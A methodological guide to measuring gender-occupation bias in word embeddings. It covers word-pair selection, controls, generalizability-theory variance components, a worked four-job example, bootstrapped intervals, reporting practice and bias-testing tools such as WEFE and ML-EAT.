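1. State the claim and its intended use. "The model places accountants closer to men" is about one job's direction, "closer to men than nurses are" is about the order of jobs, and "more so than in another model" compares models. Each needs a different calculation. The intended use decides which words are relevant: a careers site for schoolchildren has a reason to include "girl" and "boy", while a tool for hiring executives does not. The tester should also write down the smallest score that would matter, because with enough wordings even a trivial lean becomes statistically clear.

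2. Draw gender words by category from a documented pool. The categories might be pronouns, adult nouns, kinship terms and first names. Drawing at random within each category stops the tester from favouring words that give a wanted result. The 178 word sets that Antoniak and Mimno released are one possible pool. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, took 20 gender pairs from the Japanese edition of LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists have checked for reliability. Every pair must measure the same thing, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a condition for averaging over versions of a prompt.

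3. Cross every job with every pair, word form and template. If "nurse" is scored only with (she, he) and "mechanic" only with (woman, man), nobody can separate the effect of the job from that of the pair. The full grid is cheaper than it looks. With two word forms and five templates, 58 jobs need 580 vectors, and 16 gender pairs in five templates need 160. Those 740 vectors produce 46,400 bias scores.

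4. Add controls, which the next table lists. They show what scores look like when there is no gender difference to find, or when the right answer is known.

5. Repeat the analysis after centring or whitening the vectors. If a job's direction changes, it depended partly on how the model's vectors crowd together. Neither version is automatically the correct one, so the tester should report both.

6. Keep some wordings unseen until the end. The tester could set aside a quarter of the pairs in each category, settle the formula and the rules for a verdict with the rest, and then score the reserved pairs once. If they contradict the verdicts much more often than the earlier pairs contradicted each other, the tester has probably fitted the test to its words.

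### Controls

| Control | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Words of known gender | "hen", "rooster" | A pair that does not separate female from male in this model |
| Neutral words | "Tuesday", "table", "person" | A shift that affects all words, or all words about people |
| Same-gender pairs | (woman, lady) | How large a score can get with no difference in gender |
| Random pairs | (bottle, window) | Whether jobs score consistently even when gender is irrelevant |
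| Shuffled pairs | (woman, boy), (girl, man) | How much age or family role adds when the words do not match |

Neutral words matter most for claims about which gender a job leans toward. If "accountant" scores −0.02 with (woman, man) and "person" scores −0.03, "accountant" is closer to the male word but leans male less than "person" does. The tester can subtract the neutral nouns' average score from each job's score, using the same pair for both, and should report the scores before and after the subtraction.

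Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, show why words about people need their own control group. They re-examined a test of religious stereotypes and added two lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary human attributes that aren't part of any stereotype. The earlier researchers had treated an average similarity of about 0.14 as a bias that needed correcting, but a considerable share of the neutral and ordinary human words had similarities above that level. The words closest to "priest" were ordinary human attributes, not stereotypes.

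In the Google News embedding, the difference vector of two random words is typically about twice as long as that of "woman" and "man". This alone would make scores from random pairs about twice as large, so the tester should divide each score by the length of its pair's difference vector, as RIPA does. Antoniak and Mimno used random pairs as a control for their gender direction in newspaper text. With the real pairs, the words at the female end included "herself", "her" and "pregnant". With random pairs, the two ends held words such as "eurozone" and "danced", with no visible theme.

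Scores should vary more across shuffled pairs than across matched pairs. If they don't, matching the words has removed little of the variation.

### Splitting the scores into parts

Generalizability theory treats each score in the grid as a sum:

score = overall average + job effect + pair effect + remainder

The job effect is how far a job lies from the average job when all pairs count equally. The pair effect is how far a pair moves every job up or down, which is the shift described earlier. The remainder is specific to one job with one pair, and it alone reorders the jobs. In most fields the remainder also contains random error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, notes that one observation per cell isn't enough to separate the interaction from random error. Embedding models have almost no random error, so here nearly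 all of the remainder is a real interaction between job and pair.

With n jobs and k pairs, an ordinary analysis of variance gives a mean square (a measure of variation) for jobs, for pairs and for the remainder. The remainder's variance is its own mean square, and the other two follow from

job variance = (mean square for jobs − mean square for remainder) / k

pair variance = (mean square for pairs − mean square for remainder) / n

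If either estimate is negative, the usual practice is to set it to zero.

For a claim about the order of jobs, only the remainder counts as error, because a shift moves every job equally. The generalizability coefficient for an average over k pairs is

job variance / (job variance + remainder variance / k)

The reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals Cronbach's alpha when there is one score per cell. If the job variance is 1 and the remainder variance is 2, a single word pair gives a coefficient of 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging over eight pairs divides the remainder variance by eight, which raises the coefficient to 1 / (1 + 2/8), or 0.80.

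A claim about direction must also count the pair variance, because a shift can carry a job across zero. The corresponding coefficient, the index of dependability, is

job variance / (job variance + (pair variance + remainder variance) / k)

The table adds a pair variance of 1 to the same example.

| Number of pairs | Coefficient for ranking jobs | Index of dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
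| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The gap between the columns can be much wider. In the earlier example, every job scored 0.03 higher with one word pair than with the other. The remainder is therefore zero and the coefficient for ranking is a perfect 1, but the measured bias reverses direction for two of the four jobs.

Statisticians call this kind of projection a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chat models recommend, uses one to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. For a job bias test, the equivalent choice is whether to add pairs, templates or word forms.

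#### Why eight similar pairs are not enough

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent draws. Eight pairs that all describe children share the same associations with age, and averaging over them leaves those associations in place. To allow for this, the tester can split the remainder into a part that belongs to the category and a part that belongs to the individual pair. Suppose each part has a variance of 1, so that they still add up to 2:

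| Where eight pairs come from | Coefficient for ranking jobs |
|---|---|
| One category | 0.47 |
| Two categories, four pairs each | 0.62 |
| Four categories, two pairs each | 0.73 |
| Eight categories, one pair each | 0.80 |

In a rather extreme case from 2026, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measured a property of language models using test items placed inside a "wrapper" of surrounding text. Only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number came from the model, and the reliability coefficient was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would have raised the coefficient only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541. A tester who responds to an unreliable bias result by adding more jobs, rather than more wordings, could also see little improvement.

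### A worked example with four jobs

The scores in this invented table are multiplied by 100, so +8 means +0.08. The first three pairs are words for adults, and the last two are words for children.

| Job | (woman, man) | (lady, gentleman) | (adult woman, adult man) | (girl, boy) | (schoolgirl, schoolboy) | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +8 | +6 | +7 | +10 | +9 | +8.0 | +6.0 to +10.0 |
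| Mechanic | −7 | −5 | −8 | −4 | −6 | −6.0 | −8.0 to −4.0 |
| Lawyer | −3 | −2 | −4 | +3 | +1 | −1.0 | −4.6 to +2.6 |
| Clerk | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +0.4 | −1.9 to +2.7 |

Each interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 × SD / √5, where SD is the standard deviation of the job's five scores and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for five observations.

All five pairs of gender words place "nurse" on the female side and "mechanic" on the male side, and the intervals for both exclude zero. Agreement alone would be weaker evidence, because if every direction were a coin toss, all five pairs would still agree on one job in 16, or about four in a list of 58.

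"Lawyer" leans male with all three adult pairs (average −3) and female with both child pairs (average +2), so its measured bias depends on the category. "Clerk" is undetermined because the pairs disagree even within a category. For both jobs, three of the five pairs agree on a direction, so reporting only that share would hide the difference between them.

Correcting for the shift changes the lawyer result again. Averaged over the four jobs, the child pairs score 2.3 points higher than the adult pairs, which is nearly half of the lawyer's 5-point difference. Relative to the average job, "lawyer" scores −2.4 with the adult words and +0.3 with the child words, so the female lean almost disappears. Four jobs are too few to set a baseline, so a real test would use neutral nouns instead.

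The mean squares in this table are 167.8 for jobs, 7.2 for pairs and 3.2 for the remainder. The job variance is therefore (167.8 − 3.2) / 5, or 32.9, and the pair variance is (7.2 − 3.2) / 4, or 1.0. With five pairs, both coefficients are 0.98, even though half of the jobs have no settled direction. The coefficients are high because "nurse" and "mechanic" are far apart, which makes the job variance large. They describe the list as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular job has a settled direction.

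### What to report

The tester should publish every score, with its job, gender word pair, word form and template, so that readers can try other groupings. For each job, the tester should also report the share of wordings that show the same direction of bias, the average score in each category, and the spread within and between categories.

Each interval should come with a statement of what variation it covers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, computes its intervals by resampling the test scenarios and states that they leave out variation between prompts. An interval computed by resampling only jobs would similarly leave out the main uncertainty in a test of gender words.

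Bootstrapping can account for variation from both the choice of jobs and the choice of gender words. The tester draws jobs and gender pairs at random from the original lists, with replacement, until the new lists are as long as the old ones, then recomputes the result. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% interval. Each female word should stay with its male partner, because drawing them separately could compare mostly words for girls with mostly words for men. For a claim about one named job, the job should stay fixed and only the gender pairs should be redrawn.

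Sakai and colleagues trained a separate embedding on Japanese texts for each year from 1900 to 1999, and resampled both the gender words and the words for home, work or politics 1,000 times. They also removed words such as "housewife" from the home list because these specify a gender by definition. When they put five such words back as a check, the trend was nearly identical.

Their intervals were too narrow to see on the chart, which is surprising. If the scores of the 85 home words had a standard deviation of 0.05, about the same as ordinary words in the Google News embedding, the choice of those words alone would give an interval of roughly ±0.011. The whole fall in the female association of work words from 1900 to 1944 was smaller, about 0.008. The chart may show the uncertainty of the average over the 1,000 rounds, which would make the intervals about 32 times too narrow.

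Bootstrapping also works poorly with very few pairs. With five pairs, the bootstrap interval is only about 63% as wide as the one from the standard formula, so the formula is safer.

As an alternative, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model of all the individual scores. It estimates an average for each word and assumes that these averages come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the rest. With the short word lists that researchers usually use, they found wide intervals and mostly no strong reason to claim systematic bias. However, their model has no term for individual attribute words, and a test of gender pairs would need a term for each pair as well as each job.

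The simulation they use to criticize WEAT is less convincing. They generated unbiased similarities for two groups of eight words and report that about 38% of the samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. The usual t-test approximation gives about 1%, so the 38% is probably a mistake.

#### Comparing models

To compare models, the tester should first divide each model's scores by the standard deviation of its scores for ordinary words, then rank the models separately for each wording and count how often two models change places. GYROval cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues on 25 benchmark tasks for language models. In 15 of the tasks, at least two paraphrases of the same prompt produced negatively correlated rankings, so models that did well with one paraphrase tended to do badly with the other.

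*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) proposes a ratio that would also suit this problem. Adapted to jobs, it is

model-by-job-by-pair variance / (model-by-job-by-pair variance + model-by-job variance)

The model-by-job variance measures differences between the models' job profiles that hold for every gender pair, while the other term measures differences that hold only for particular pairs. A ratio near 1 would mean that the test measures a combination of model and gender pair rather than the model itself.

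All these figures are uncertain when few models are tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be almost anywhere from useless to good. The study projected that a design six times as large would raise the coefficient to only 0.51.

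### Existing tools and practice

The most developed tool for static embeddings is WEFE, a free Python library. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020), in *WEFE*, introduced it as a framework for comparing bias measures. The user defines a "query", which combines gender words with words for jobs or other concepts, and runs it on several embeddings. In their own comparison of seven embeddings, the ranks for gender bias depended partly on the measure:

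| Embedding | WEAT | WEAT effect size | Relative norm distance | Relative negative sentiment bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| word2vec, debiased | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| word2vec, Google News | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Rank 1 is the least biased. The two least biased embeddings keep their places fairly well, while the other two move by up to three places. The gender words came from a single earlier paper, so these ranks don't show the effect of changing them. Badilla and colleagues caution that the choice of words may well affect the rankings. The method also averages the absolute values of the scores, so +0.05 and −0.05 count as equally biased and a reversal in the direction of bias doesn't show up.

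To test wording with WEFE, a user should create one query for each gender pair and keep the signed scores. The library can run many queries on many embeddings with one command. According to its *Bias Measurement* guide, WEFE can also look up lower-case and capitalised forms, and by default it gives no result if more than 20% of the words in any set are missing from the embedding. In the guide's example, all 34 European American names were missing from a GloVe embedding until the user converted them to lower case.

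In the guide's gender example, WEFE's significance test shuffles the 16 gender words between the female and male lists and finds a p-value of 0.09. The p-value shows how unusual the original division of those 16 words is, but, as Antoniak and Mimno point out, permutation tests don't account for words outside the chosen lists.

WEFE is less useful for current models because *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) leaves context-sensitive embeddings to future work. *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a Python package that runs WEAT-type tests on both words and sentences, but the user must specify how to extract the vectors. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes a tool that covers several European languages, and warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed.

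*ML-EAT* improves on WEAT, which reports a single number, by giving results at three levels. The first is the usual effect size. The second tests each group of target words separately for whether it leans towards either set of attribute words. The third gives the average similarities and their standard deviations. In the GloVe embedding that Caliskan and colleagues used, the test of mathematics and arts against male and female words has a significant effect size of 1.05. At the second level, neither subject leans significantly towards either gender. At the third, mathematics has an average similarity of 0.10 to male words and 0.09 to female words, and arts has 0.23 and 0.24.

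The second level gives nine possible patterns, depending on whether each group leans one way, the other way or neither. These patterns can be less sensitive to wording than the effect size is. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, putting the attribute words into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind" changed the effect size of a race test from +1.05 to −1.20, and both results were significant. With either wording, though, images of both Black and White people were closer to unpleasant words, so the pattern stayed the same. The third level can also reveal that a model is unsuitable. In the smallest version of GPT-2, for example, the average similarities in all ten tests were between 0.97 and 0.99. But ML-EAT still pools the gender words, so a tester would have to run it separately for each category.

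Antoniak and Mimno's advice on documentation applies to any testing tool. They recommend tracing where each word set came from, defining the concept it should represent and explaining the choice of words. Testers should also check word frequency, part of speech, similarity and pairing, and compare the set with alternatives. They also recommend publishing the full lists and giving each set a unique label that identifies the experiment it was used in. While collecting word sets, Antoniak and Mimno found contradictory versions of the same project's words in different places, and they never found the full list for one paper.

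### Objections

Averaging over many pairs can hide a real difference between "girl" and "woman", and the result depends on the mix of words. The lawyer in the worked example averages −1 because three of the five pairs describe adults. With one adult pair at −3 and four child pairs at +2, the average would be +1. A test can avoid this problem by treating the category as a fixed choice and averaging only within it. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this with two types of writing task, analysing each type separately and treating the individual tasks and raters as samples. An overall average makes sense only if the intended use gives a reason to weight the categories in a particular way.

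Adding more wordings also can't remove an error that they all share, such as the effect of sports coverage on "coach". Suppose this effect shifts the score by −0.02 with every gender pair, and individual pairs vary around that shift with a standard deviation of 0.04. An average over 16 pairs then has a standard error of 0.01. More pairs would narrow the interval further, but around a value that is wrong by 0.02. Neutral words would not reveal this error because it affects only one job, so the tester still needs an outside standard.

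The large grid takes little computing, but people have to choose the words, check their meanings and read the results. With 16 pairs and five templates, it also gives 80 versions of each job's score, so a vendor or critic could report only the one that suits them. Publishing the plan in advance and all the scores afterwards makes such selection visible. Even without selective reporting, separate tests of 58 jobs at the 5% level would find a lean in about three jobs if none had one. Testers can reduce these false findings with a stricter threshold or a hierarchical model.

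A team with little time can first run a pilot that crosses a few jobs with many gender-word pairs, templates and word forms. The team can then use the variance components to find which of these features interacts least with the jobs, and include fewer versions of it in the full test.
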